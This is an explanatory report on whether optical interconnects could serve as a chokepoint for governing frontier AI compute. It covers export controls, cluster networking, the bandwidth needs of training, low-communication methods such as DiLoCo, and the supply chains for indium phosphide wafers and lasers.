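# Optical Interconnects as a Chokepoint for Governing Frontier AI Compute

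## Why large AI clusters are wired with light

An optical interconnect is a link that carries data between machines as light in a glass fibre. AI data centres use very large numbers of these links because their chips have to exchange data continuously while they train a model together. These chips, called accelerators, are built for AI calculations and include Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. The United States already restricts who may buy the most advanced accelerators. A newer and less settled question is whether a government could also limit large AI projects by restricting the parts of the links between accelerators.

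US restrictions on AI chips date from October 2022 and keep changing. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes them, relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The BIS *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and adds licence requirements for five more countries. According to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), the rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies use chips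 over the internet that they could not legally import.

All of these rules apply to chips, but training a very large model in a reasonable time also requires a fast network between them. Without one, a buyer with 50,000 accelerators can only run many modest jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore suggests allowing chip sales but capping the networking between chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise call high-bandwidth interconnection essential for training frontier systems "based on current training techniques", an important qualification because other techniques might need less bandwidth.

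### Clusters and their two networks

A cluster is a set of accelerators wired together to work on one job. The job has to be split because no single chip has the memory or speed to train the largest models, which have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each accelerator computes its share of a training step, then all of them exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the parameters. None can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so one slow link holds up the whole group. Past a certain point, the accelerators spend their time waiting for data, and buying more of them helps less than buying a better network.

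Two networks carry data between accelerators. The scale-up network, the faster of the two, joins accelerators within a server, a rack or a few racks. The scale-out network joins those servers and racks into the full cluster. In the comparison below, the distances come from Huang and colleagues. The other figures come from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), by Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues at Lightmatter, a company that sells optical links.

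| | Scale-up network | Scale-out network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Millimetres to several metres | 1 metre to 2 kilometres |
| Accelerators joined | Fewer than 1,024 | More than 100,000 |
| Bandwidth per accelerator | More than 12,800 Gb/s (1,600 GB/s) | 1,600 Gb/s (200 GB/s) |
| Delay | 100–250 nanoseconds | 2–10 microseconds |

Nvidia has built its scale-up networks with copper. Its 2024 design joins 72 GPUs in a rack, and optical modules for those links would have drawn 20 kilowatts of the rack's 120-kilowatt power budget, according to figures that Bernadskiy and colleagues cite. Huawei's CloudMatrix design instead joins up to 384 accelerators in an all-optical scale-up network. A shortage of optical parts would therefore affect a Huawei cluster of this kind more than an Nvidia cluster of the same size, because the Huawei cluster needs them for both its scale-up and scale-out networks.

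Scale-out links in large AI clusters have little alternative to optics. In an ordinary corporate data centre, the first switch sits in the same rack as the servers, and short copper cables connect them. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* explains that in large AI halls this switch moves to the end of the row, so server-to-switch links need optics as well as switch-to-switch links. In a conference presentation, NVIDIA (2025) put the power draw of the optical modules at 2.3 megawatts for a conventional cloud site with 100,000 servers and 40 megawatts for an AI site with the same number. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) counts nearly 18,500 modules in a single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 systems.

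### How far copper reaches

Copper is cheaper than fibre, uses less power and adds less delay, so engineers use it wherever it works. But its losses grow with the signal's frequency. At higher frequencies, current flows mostly near the wire's surface, which increases resistance, and the insulation turns more of the signal's energy into heat. Laser Focus World's *‘Optics when you must’ arrives for data centers* gives the example of a 50-gigahertz signal, which can lose more than 90% of its power over two metres of high-quality cable.

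Fibre barely has this problem. In *Lecture 16*, from a university course on high-speed links, Palermo (2025) gives a loss of about 0.25 decibels per kilometre for fibre and about 100 for coaxial copper cable at 10 gigahertz. A loss of 10 decibels cuts a signal to a tenth of its power, which would take about 100 metres of that copper or 40 kilometres of the fibre.

Copper's practical reach depends on the speed of each lane (one of the parallel channels that make up a link). At 100 Gb/s per lane, NVIDIA's *Copper DAC and LACC Cables Overview* lists lengths of 0.5 to 2 metres for plain ("passive") cables, 3 metres for passive cables that split in two, and 3 to 5 metres for cables with a small amplifier at each end. At 200 Gb/s per lane, the speed of the newest equipment, Bernadskiy and colleagues put the reach of passive copper at about 1 metre. That may be a little pessimistic, given their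 employer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Achieving Reliable 2m+ DAC Connectivity For AI Scale Networks* presents more than 2 metres as attainable with better circuitry at the ends. Marvell, which makes chips for amplified cables, rates those cables at 2 to 2.5 metres at this speed. At 400 Gb/s per lane, Bernadskiy and colleagues expect passive copper to reach tens of centimetres.

The longest copper figure, an outlier, is a 9-metre cable that Marvell has shown for 800 Gb/s links. The cable reaches that length because it contains signal processors, the same class of chip found in most optical modules. It is long enough to span several racks but not a hall.

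Designers could also keep copper by running more lanes at a lower speed, but the edge of the package, where the lanes come out, has too little room for them. Huang and colleagues calculate that an accelerator with 1,800 GB/s of scale-up bandwidth, counting both directions, needs 72 lanes even at 200 Gb/s each, and memory chips already occupy most of that edge.

### The path of a bit through a transceiver

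An optical transceiver is a plug-in module, about the size of a finger, that turns electrical signals into light and back. When one accelerator sends a gradient to another that is sixty metres away, the data goes from the server's network card to a transceiver, crosses a fibre to a second transceiver in a switch, and leaves the switch through a third.

The electrical signal degrades before it is converted to light. Modules plug into the front panel of a switch or server, typically 15 to 30 centimetres from the chip they serve, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. NVIDIA puts the electrical loss over this distance at up to 22 decibels for a 200 Gb/s lane, so at worst less than 1% of the power arrives. Most modules therefore start with a digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that recovers the bits from the distorted waveform and re-times them.

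A driver then amplifies the cleaned signal to the voltage the optical parts need. A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator lets more or less of it through as the voltage changes. Current links use four brightness levels instead of two, so each pulse carries two bits. Simpler designs omit the modulator and vary the laser's own output instead, but Palermo notes that this also shifts the laser's colour slightly, which blurs the pulses over a long fibre. Most high-speed lasers for these links are made of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that ordinary chip factories do not handle.

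The fibre's glass core bends light more strongly than the glass around it, so the beam reflects back inwards whenever it meets the boundary. Over 100 metres to 2 kilometres, Huang and colleagues allow for 4 to 6 decibels of loss in the fibre and connectors combined. At the far end, a photodiode detects the light and converts it into a weak electric current. An amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage, and a second signal processor removes the remaining distortion before the bit enters the switch as an electrical signal.

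Data flows in both directions, so every module contains several copies of both halves of this chain. The 800 Gb/s modules that the network equipment maker Juniper describes run eight 100 Gb/s channels in parallel. NVIDIA counts eight lasers in a conventional 1,600 Gb/s link. Controls could therefore target signal processors, drivers, lasers, modulators or detectors, which come from different firms in different countries.

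Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals from the plug-in module into the same package as the switch or accelerator chip. This cuts the electrical loss to about 4 decibels and can make the module's signal processor unnecessary. NVIDIA says it reduces power use from around 30 watts per interface to as little as 9.

### What would make optics a chokepoint

An export control is a government rule that bans the transfer of particular goods, software or know-how to particular countries or users, or requires a licence for it. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that has few producers, that buyers cannot easily replace and that a government can control. Officials and analysts use the word for computing power as a whole. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, for example, calls it "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race". Others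 doubt that hardware is still a chokepoint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI capability.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 think-tank review, lists the persistent problems with chip controls as smuggling, uneven rules among allies, the target's ability to find other routes, and the cost to US firms. These problems suggest four tests for any new control, and a control that fails any one of them badly is unlikely to be worth having.

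Supply has to be concentrated where the government imposing the controls, or its allies, can restrict it. American Action Forum notes that US rules have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, and that foreign companies filled the gap. Optics has to be checked part by part because Chinese companies assemble most of the modules, while the most demanding components inside them are mostly American or Japanese.

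The part must also have no good substitute, whether a rival part or a way of training that needs less of it. A control still has some value if a substitute arrives late. American Action Forum says that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the other side's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. This test is therefore better answered with the number of years a substitute would take than with a yes or no.

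Enforcers have to be able to detect evasion. Chips continue to reach banned buyers mainly because enforcers cannot track them at scale, and optical modules are smaller and more numerous than chips. For accelerators, O'Gara and colleagues discuss having the chip answer a coded challenge from a server at a known location, so that the response time can be used to estimate the chip's distance from the server. An ordinary transceiver seems poorly suited to this. It converts signals and, as the market research firm Cignal AI (2026) points out, has no external management connection of its own.

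Lastly, the control should harm its target more than the government that imposes it. Transceivers are cheap relative to the GPUs they serve, so a shortage can do disproportionate harm. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) warns that one missing batch can leave a billion dollars' worth of GPUs idle. This applies to any country's GPUs, and Counterpoint Research was writing about American ones, after reports that the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on new Chinese modules. The same test applies to an import ban as to an export control, and analysts who considered this ban were mostly alarmed for the United States. One said in Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say* that modules were already in short supply. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese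 optical networking gear* reported that Microsoft had taken its objections to the White House.

### Three uses of a control

The test results depend on who is controlling whom. The option closest to current policy is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls on China to optical interconnects. The aim would be to keep China from connecting its own or smuggled accelerators into very large clusters. Success would depend on the components that Chinese module makers still buy abroad.

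China could also restrict supplies of finished modules and of materials further up the chain, which the American data-centre industry depends on. Cignal AI thinks China's controls on rare earths could choke off indium phosphide processes and small optical components that every module maker needs, and calls an exchange of such measures "mutually assured destruction".

States might instead agree to limit one another, to slow the development of dangerous systems everywhere. The harm test then means something different, because each side accepts limits on condition that the other does too, and detecting violations matters most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping fast links between accelerators within a small group, or pod, while cutting links between pods from about 400 Gb/s to perhaps 1 Mb/s, a factor of 400,000, so that a large training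 run would take about a hundred times as long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that developers may be able to train with less bandwidth, citing Google DeepMind work that spread training across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. How low the limit would have to be is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, found no quantitative analysis of what threshold would stop frontier training without affecting ordinary scientific computing.

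## How much bandwidth training needs and how far it can be cut

Whether a shortage of optical links would stop a large training run depends on how much data the accelerators exchange, how far it travels and how long they can wait for it. Developers can change all three by dividing the work differently when links are scarce.

### Four ways to divide the work

Large runs usually combine several of four methods.

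Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and a different share of the training text. Each replica calculates its own gradients, and once per step the replicas exchange and average them so that the copies stay identical. The replicas can start exchanging gradients before they have calculated all of them, because they work backward from the model's last layer to its first.

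Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications inside each layer across several accelerators. The accelerators combine their partial results about four times per layer, twice on the forward pass through the model and twice on the backward pass. Each must wait for this step to finish before continuing, so developers keep this traffic on the scale-up network, usually within one server.

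Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into successive stages on different accelerators. Each stage sends its results to the next, and gradients return in the opposite direction. Data moves between accelerators only at the boundaries between stages, so the traffic is light enough for the scale-out network.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across accelerators. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each token's data therefore has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. Developers try to keep this traffic on the scale-up network too, but a large model can have more experts than one server holds.

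The scale-out network then carries only gradients, pipeline results and any expert traffic not kept within the scale-up network. For example, according to the reference page *multicluster training*, Google fits one replica of the model into each "superpod", a large block of Google's own accelerators, and uses data parallelism between superpods and between data centres.

### One training step in numbers

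Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. The time for a step is therefore:

compute time ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per step ÷ (accelerators × effective speed)

Effective speed is what an accelerator sustains in practice, which is well below its rated maximum.

The standard method for exchanging gradients is a ring all-reduce. Each device splits its gradients into pieces and passes them to its neighbour. The devices add up the pieces on the first trip round the ring and distribute the totals on the second. With *k* devices, each one sends 2 × (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* times the size of its gradients, which is almost twice their size for a long ring.

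For example, a model of 400 billion parameters might train on 16 million tokens per step, using 16,384 accelerators that each run at an effective 400 teraFLOP/s (400 trillion operations per second). These numbers are close to those Meta published for its Llama 3 405B model in 2024. Each step needs 3.84 × 10¹⁹ operations and the cluster performs 6.55 × 10¹⁸ per second, so the computation takes about 5.9 seconds.

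If each replica occupies 128 accelerators, there are 128 replicas, and each accelerator holds about 3.1 billion parameters. The gradients for those parameters take up 6.25 GB at two bytes each, and each accelerator sends twice that, 12.5 GB, in every step.

| Bandwidth per accelerator | Time to exchange gradients | Step time, full overlap with computation | Step time, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
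| 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s) | 0.25 s | 5.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 5 GB/s (40 Gb/s) | 2.5 s | 5.9 s | 8.4 s |
| 0.5 GB/s (4 Gb/s) | 25 s | 25 s | 31 s |

The backward pass takes 3.9 seconds, about two-thirds of the step. After a tenfold cut in bandwidth, the exchange takes 2.5 seconds and can in principle run entirely during the backward pass. After a hundredfold cut, it takes 25 seconds, which is longer than the whole step, so no scheduling can fully overlap it with computation. The accelerators would be idle more than three-quarters of the time, and the run would take four to five times as long.

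In practice the window for overlap is shorter than 3.9 seconds, because developers often split each step's data into several small batches, and the final gradients only become available during the last one. A tenfold cut in bandwidth would therefore lengthen training by between zero and about 43%. That would inconvenience a developer but would not stop anyone from training the model.

Dividing the exchange time by the compute time gives a more general result. The number of parameters appears in both and cancels out:

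exchange time ÷ compute time ≈ ⅔ × accelerators × effective speed ÷ (group size × bandwidth × tokens per step)

Bandwidth here is in bytes per second. A larger model can train over links of the same speed as long as the groups stay the same size. A larger cluster needs faster links unless the developer also raises the number of tokens per step, and beyond some point the model learns less per token as steps get larger. Controls on bandwidth would therefore tend to affect developers who want to finish a run quickly more than those who can wait.

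### What the example leaves out

Latency, the delay before data arrives, matters little inside one building but more between distant cities. Within a building, sending data nearly twice around a ring of 128 devices takes 254 hops. At 10 microseconds per hop, that adds about 2.5 milliseconds.

The example also covers only gradient traffic. If the model's layers are 16,384 numbers wide, with eight accelerators sharing each layer and eight layers per pipeline stage, each accelerator also has about 1 GB of pipeline traffic and about 230 GB of tensor traffic per step. At 50 GB/s, the tensor traffic would take 4.6 seconds, and the accelerators would be idle for most of that time. A cluster therefore needs its scale-up network even if the rest of its network is cut back.

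Expert traffic is the more serious omission, because many of the largest models now use experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them for each token. In each of 58 layers, it sends the token to eight experts as a vector of 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, sending this data out and back in both the forward and backward passes takes about 27 MB per token. An accelerator running at 400 teraFLOP/s would finish its share of the computation for a token in about 0.55 milliseconds, so it would need roughly 48 GB/s for expert traffic alone if every trip crossed the scale-out network.

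A tenfold cut in bandwidth would seriously impair training for a model like this. The developer would have to keep most of the traffic between tokens and experts on the scale-up network, use fewer bits per number, or limit how many servers each token can visit, as DeepSeek did when it trained on chips with slowed links. Larger scale-up networks make the first option easier.

Bandwidth per accelerator also differs from bandwidth between sites. Suppose a developer splits the example cluster in half between two cities. Each half can first add up its own gradients, so only one set of totals, 800 GB, has to cross in each direction per step. That takes about 1,100 Gb/s, which two ordinary 800 Gb/s links can carry, while the accelerators' own ports add up to 6.5 million Gb/s. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports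 a simulation consistent with this estimate, in which a 405-billion-parameter model with a slower step of 26 seconds needs 324 Gb/s for the accelerators to spend 95% of their time computing.

So even ordinary training can span sites without many long-distance links, and most of the optical modules are inside the buildings. *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who called training across data centres "inevitable" at the scale models are reaching.

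### How many transceivers a cluster needs

A large scale-out network typically has three layers of switches. Accelerator ports connect to the first layer, the first layer connects to the second, and the second connects to the third. If every layer carries the full bandwidth, the network needs three links for each accelerator port, one per layer. Each link has two ends, so there are up to six ends per port.

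The number of modules is lower because copper can replace the first link where the switch is close enough, and because a module at a switch often serves two links. For example, an 800 Gb/s module can hold two 400 Gb/s ports. The table assumes one 400 Gb/s port per accelerator, with a single-port module at the accelerator and twin-port modules at the switches.

| Design | Optical link ends per accelerator | Modules per accelerator |
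|---|---|---|
| Every link optical, full bandwidth in all layers | 6 | 3.5 |
| Copper to the first switch | 4 | 2 |
| Copper to the first switch, top layer at one-seventh of full bandwidth | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The last row corresponds to Meta's Llama 3 cluster, which had about 24,000 GPUs on a three-layer network with 400 Gb/s ports, according to Meta's published account. Each first-layer switch sat in the same rack as its 16 GPUs, and the top layer had one-seventh of full bandwidth. If the links within the rack were copper, the cluster needed about 28,000 modules.

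The ratio may be somewhat higher at newer sites, judging by NVIDIA's power figures. It gives 40 megawatts for the modules at an AI site with 100,000 servers. At around 30 watts per module, that implies about 1.3 million modules, or 1.7 to 3.3 per accelerator if each server has four to eight accelerators.

A developer who can get only a third of the modules for a full network does not have to shrink the cluster to a third of its size, because thinning the upper layers, as Meta did by choice, cuts the module count from 3.5 to about 1 if the first links can be copper. Older parts would also help, since with 100 Gb/s ports the gradient exchange in the example takes one second and still fits within the backward pass. A control on optics would have to deny nearly all modules, including slow ones, to stop a run of this kind.

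### Training with rare exchanges

The calculation so far assumes that replicas average their gradients at every step. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which drops that assumption. It divides the accelerators into islands. Each island has fast links inside, holds a full copy of the model and works on its own for many steps. One round goes as follows:

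1. All islands start from the same parameters.
2. Each island trains on its own data for *H* steps, often between 30 and 100. It uses an ordinary "inner" optimiser, usually AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's adjustment from the recent history of its gradients.
3. Each island subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting point. The difference is its "outer gradient".
4. The islands average their outer gradients. This is the only time they communicate.
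5. An "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters, and every island begins the next round from the result.

In symbols, with *M* islands, shared parameters θ and island *m*'s parameters θₘ:

Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ), then new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The outer optimiser uses momentum, so each update keeps part of the direction of earlier rounds. With no momentum and a learning rate of 1, the method would average the islands' parameters, which gives noticeably worse models.

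Suppose the 16,384 accelerators in the worked example form eight islands of 2,048, and the islands synchronise with each other every 100 steps. At 0.5 GB/s per accelerator, each exchange takes about 22 seconds, but the exchanges are now just under ten minutes apart. The hundredfold cut in bandwidth, which previously made training four to five times slower, now slows it by about 4%.

The basic method still sends everything in one burst while all the islands wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The islands synchronise a few layers at a time on a rotating schedule, which cut peak bandwidth eightfold in a 24-layer model. They keep training while data is in transit and merge the result one or more steps later. They also reduce each number in the outer gradient to four bits before sending it.

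The Streaming DiLoCo paper compares its method with ordinary training on a model of 1 billion parameters. Over 250 billion tokens, ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between the two sites, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes. The paper estimates that on a 1 Gb/s link, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the Streaming DiLoCo run 8.75 hours, compared with 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, Streaming DiLoCo needed a link of 1 to 5 Gb/s between sites, instead of about 300 Gb/s for ordinary training.

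Not all of these techniques work on their own. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap with a five-step delay but without the rotating schedule, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removed the need for islands to keep pace with one another, so an island that fails or falls behind no longer holds up the others. A central program collects updates from whichever islands are ready, weights them by how much text each has processed, and sends the merged parameters back.

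Google's main motive for this method was reliability. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight decoupled islands spent 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when it could continue on the surviving chips. The method also allows different generations of chips to share a run. Large developers therefore have reasons to improve low-communication training even if they can buy all the optics they want. A government that restricts optics should expect the techniques to keep improving.

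### What the experiments found

The largest training run over ordinary internet connections was done outside the big companies. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least one server of eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The table compares their run with the main studies from Google.

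| Study | Largest model in the comparison | Islands | Steps between exchanges | Saving | Quality against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 1 billion parameters (250 billion tokens) | 2 | 100 | 400 times less data | Same loss (2.45) |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 or 4 | 30 | More than 100 times less communication | Loss 0.19% lower with 2 islands, 0.29% higher with 4 |
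| Decoupled DiLoCo team | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | 0.84 Gb/s instead of 198 (simulated, 5 billion parameters) | Text score 68.0 against 67.8; image score 55.3 against 56.2 |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | 146-fold compression of each exchange | No matched comparison |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Making up for a small percentage increase in loss can take a much larger percentage increase in computation. In the fits that Charles and colleagues made for ordinary training, loss is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of about 0.095, and the amount of training text grows along with the model. Offsetting a 0.29% higher loss therefore takes about 3% more parameters and 6% more computation. Most developers would accept that if they could not do the training run otherwise.

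The penalty grows with the number of islands and has mostly shrunk as models get larger. With eight islands, Charles and colleagues measured a loss 3.9% above ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% above it at 2.4 billion. Their curves for four islands and ordinary training cross at around 4 billion parameters, beyond which four islands should do better. In the test runs, however, four islands did 0.18% worse at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% worse at 10 billion. These gaps are small, and the researchers had predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them, but it is too early to say that the penalty disappears at scale.

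Longer intervals between exchanges also reduce model quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that in small language-model tests with two machines, lengthening the interval from 128 to 512 steps raised perplexity (another measure of prediction error) from 35.4 to 36.4. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long intervals better.

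How far the exchanges can shrink depends on the method of compression. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that four bits per number raised the loss by only 0.09%, while two bits raised it by 32%. Yet Lidin and colleagues successfully used two bits while sending only 64 of every 4,096 values. This probably worked because each participant kept what it had not sent and added it to its next update, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

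Two of these runs also tested real long-distance links. The Decoupled DiLoCo run trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight compute islands across the United States, at about the speed of the same set-up in one data centre. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work (Douillard, 2026), reports that the links ran at 2 to 5 Gb/s and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper itself calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for the conventional run.

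In the Covenant run, participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. The stated limits were 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. The upload limit is hard to reconcile with the compression figures, which imply that each participant uploaded about 2 GB per round. At 110 Mb/s, that would take more than two minutes. The limits may have applied to each GPU instead of each server, but even then a server would have needed no more than 4 Gb/s.

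The resulting model's quality is harder to judge. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The run is good evidence that a model of this size can be trained over home-grade connections, but weaker evidence that training this way doesn't reduce quality.

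### What this leaves open at frontier scale

No published run comes close to the frontier. The Covenant run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, around 5% of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Google's controlled comparisons stop at 9 or 10 billion parameters, and its mixture-of-experts tests stop at 3.8 billion active parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a framework for training models above 100 billion parameters over slow links, but a framework is far from a finished frontier model. Companies may have gone further without publishing.

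The number of islands is the bigger uncertainty for a control on optics. DiLoCo cuts traffic between islands, but each island must still hold the whole model and connect its own accelerators at full speed. Eight islands of 2,048 accelerators would need tens of thousands of optical modules in total. A developer with almost no optics would have to make each island small enough to connect with copper.

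Such an island could just barely hold a trillion-parameter model. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for the parameters and inner optimiser, or 12 terabytes for a trillion parameters. NVIDIA's copper-wired rack of 72 GPUs has a little over 13 terabytes of fast memory, which would leave little room for the intermediate results of training. Spreading the outer optimiser's data over ordinary server memory, as Douillard and colleagues suggest, would help.

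But a cluster of 16,384 accelerators would then consist of almost 230 islands, and the studies above tested no more than about 20. Charles and colleagues fitted a single formula to all their runs, in which loss rises with the number of islands to the power 0.0116. Extrapolating that formula very far beyond the data, to 230 islands, gives a loss about 6.5% higher than with one island, and making up the difference would take three to four times as much computation. This probably overstates the penalty for large models, because the formula doesn't account for the gap's tendency to shrink as models grow. However, the Decoupled DiLoCo team got slightly worse results with 16 islands than with eight, though with a small model and little training text.

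Traffic can become a problem again as the number of islands grows. In the Covenant scheme, each participant downloads the updates of all the others, which comes to about 40 GB per round with 20 participants. With 2,000 participants, each would download about 4,000 GB, unless some machines added updates together before passing them on. *NoLoCo* (2025) avoids the problem by dropping the step in which all participants exchange updates, and reports faster training than DiLoCo across a range of model sizes and numbers of machines.

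Each island doesn't have to hold the full model either. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run from 2025 that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model using pipeline parallelism over slow links, with the model's layers spread across separate machines. Doing this at larger scales would require sending far more intermediate results between machines and compressing them heavily.

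I would be overconfident if I drew a single threshold from this evidence, but both ends of the range look fairly secure.

A developer with a few large, well-connected clusters could probably cut the bandwidth between them a hundredfold with little loss of training efficiency. Present evidence suggests that the loss would be large for a developer confined to copper-connected racks, though nobody has tried training this way at scale.

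### Reinforcement learning and inference

All of these experiments concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo argued in January 2025 that progress was shifting towards "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by using more computation on each one. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success.

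The attempts need little bandwidth between groups of accelerators. In each step of the worked example, a group of 128 accelerators sends 1,600 GB of gradients, while the 125,000 tokens it trains on take up about half a megabyte. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies on this difference. Its limit on links between pods (of 128 chips, for example) would let through the tokens of a model in use but not training gradients. Inference can still need a lot of bandwidth inside each group, because a model with many experts sends tokens between accelerators when it answers questions as well as when it trains.

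Reinforcement learning can therefore run in two parts. Many small, poorly connected groups of accelerators generate attempts, and one well-connected cluster trains on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. But accelerators generate text less efficiently than they train, and developers may discard many attempts, so generation can take up much of the hardware. A shortage of optics would restrict this kind of training less than it would restrict pretraining.

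The largest transfer is the updated model, which the learning cluster has to send to the other groups from time to time. At one byte per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model is 400 GB. Sending it over a 10 Gb/s link takes a little over five minutes, and the groups can keep working with the old version in the meantime. At the 1 Mb/s proposed for links between pods, one update would take 37 days, unless the developer found a way to send only compressed changes.

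## Who makes each part of an optical link

Chinese companies assemble most optical modules, so a US control on China would have to target the parts they buy abroad. American and Japanese companies make most of the fastest lasers, and two American companies design most of the signal processors. China has large producers of its own at most other stages.

### Indium phosphide wafers

Most high-speed lasers start as indium phosphide wafers, thin discs cut from a single large crystal. Three companies control over 90% of the supply, according to the investor newsletter Global Semi Research: Sumitomo Electric of Japan with about 42%, the American company AXT with about 36% and JX of Japan with about 13%. Another newsletter, P Equity Research, gives their shares as 40%, 35% and 15%. *The Indium Phosphide Squeeze*, by abhayterminal, puts Sumitomo and AXT at 30 to 35% each.

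These figures are rough. Global Semi Research also lists capacities of about 800,000 wafers a year for Sumitomo, 300,000 for AXT and 200,000 for JX, which would give Sumitomo more than 60% of the total. Sumitomo may have been running well below capacity, or the numbers may mix wafers of different sizes.

AXT is an American company, but it grows its crystals in China through its subsidiary Beijing Tongmei and needs Chinese licences to export them. About a third of world supply therefore already comes from China. If Japan stopped selling wafers to Chinese laser makers, those companies could buy from Tongmei, and China might retaliate by blocking Tongmei's exports to Western laser makers.

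Adding capacity is slow because the material is hard to work with. It tends to decompose at its melting point, its crystals often grow with defects, and the finished wafers break easily. According to abhayterminal, less than 30% of production is usable. Sumitomo plans to expand capacity by 40%, which its management has said could take two and a half to three years. Laser makers then need 12 to 18 months or more to qualify a new wafer by testing whether it yields reliable devices. A newcomer would probably need about four years to sell in volume.

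Before a wafer is made into lasers, a company grows thin crystalline layers on its surface, a step called epitaxy. P Equity Research names Landmark Optoelectronics of Taiwan, IntelliEPI of Texas and IQE of Britain as the specialists. Some laser makers, including Coherent of the United States, do this step themselves.

### Lasers

Data-centre modules mainly use three kinds of laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser and a modulator on one indium phosphide chip. A continuous-wave laser, also made of indium phosphide, supplies a steady beam, which a separate silicon photonics chip modulates. A vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser (VCSEL) emits light upwards from the surface of a gallium arsenide chip. It is cheap, but its signal does not carry as far.

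A Chinese optical-component maker's draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX) divides the data-centre optics market by technology, using estimates from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

| Technology | Sales in 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon photonics, with continuous-wave lasers | $6.5 billion | $56.0 billion |
| EML | $5.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| VCSEL | $4.7 billion | $3.0 billion |

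Almost 30% of the 2025 market used lasers that need no indium phosphide, though Frost & Sullivan expects that part of the market to shrink after 2027.

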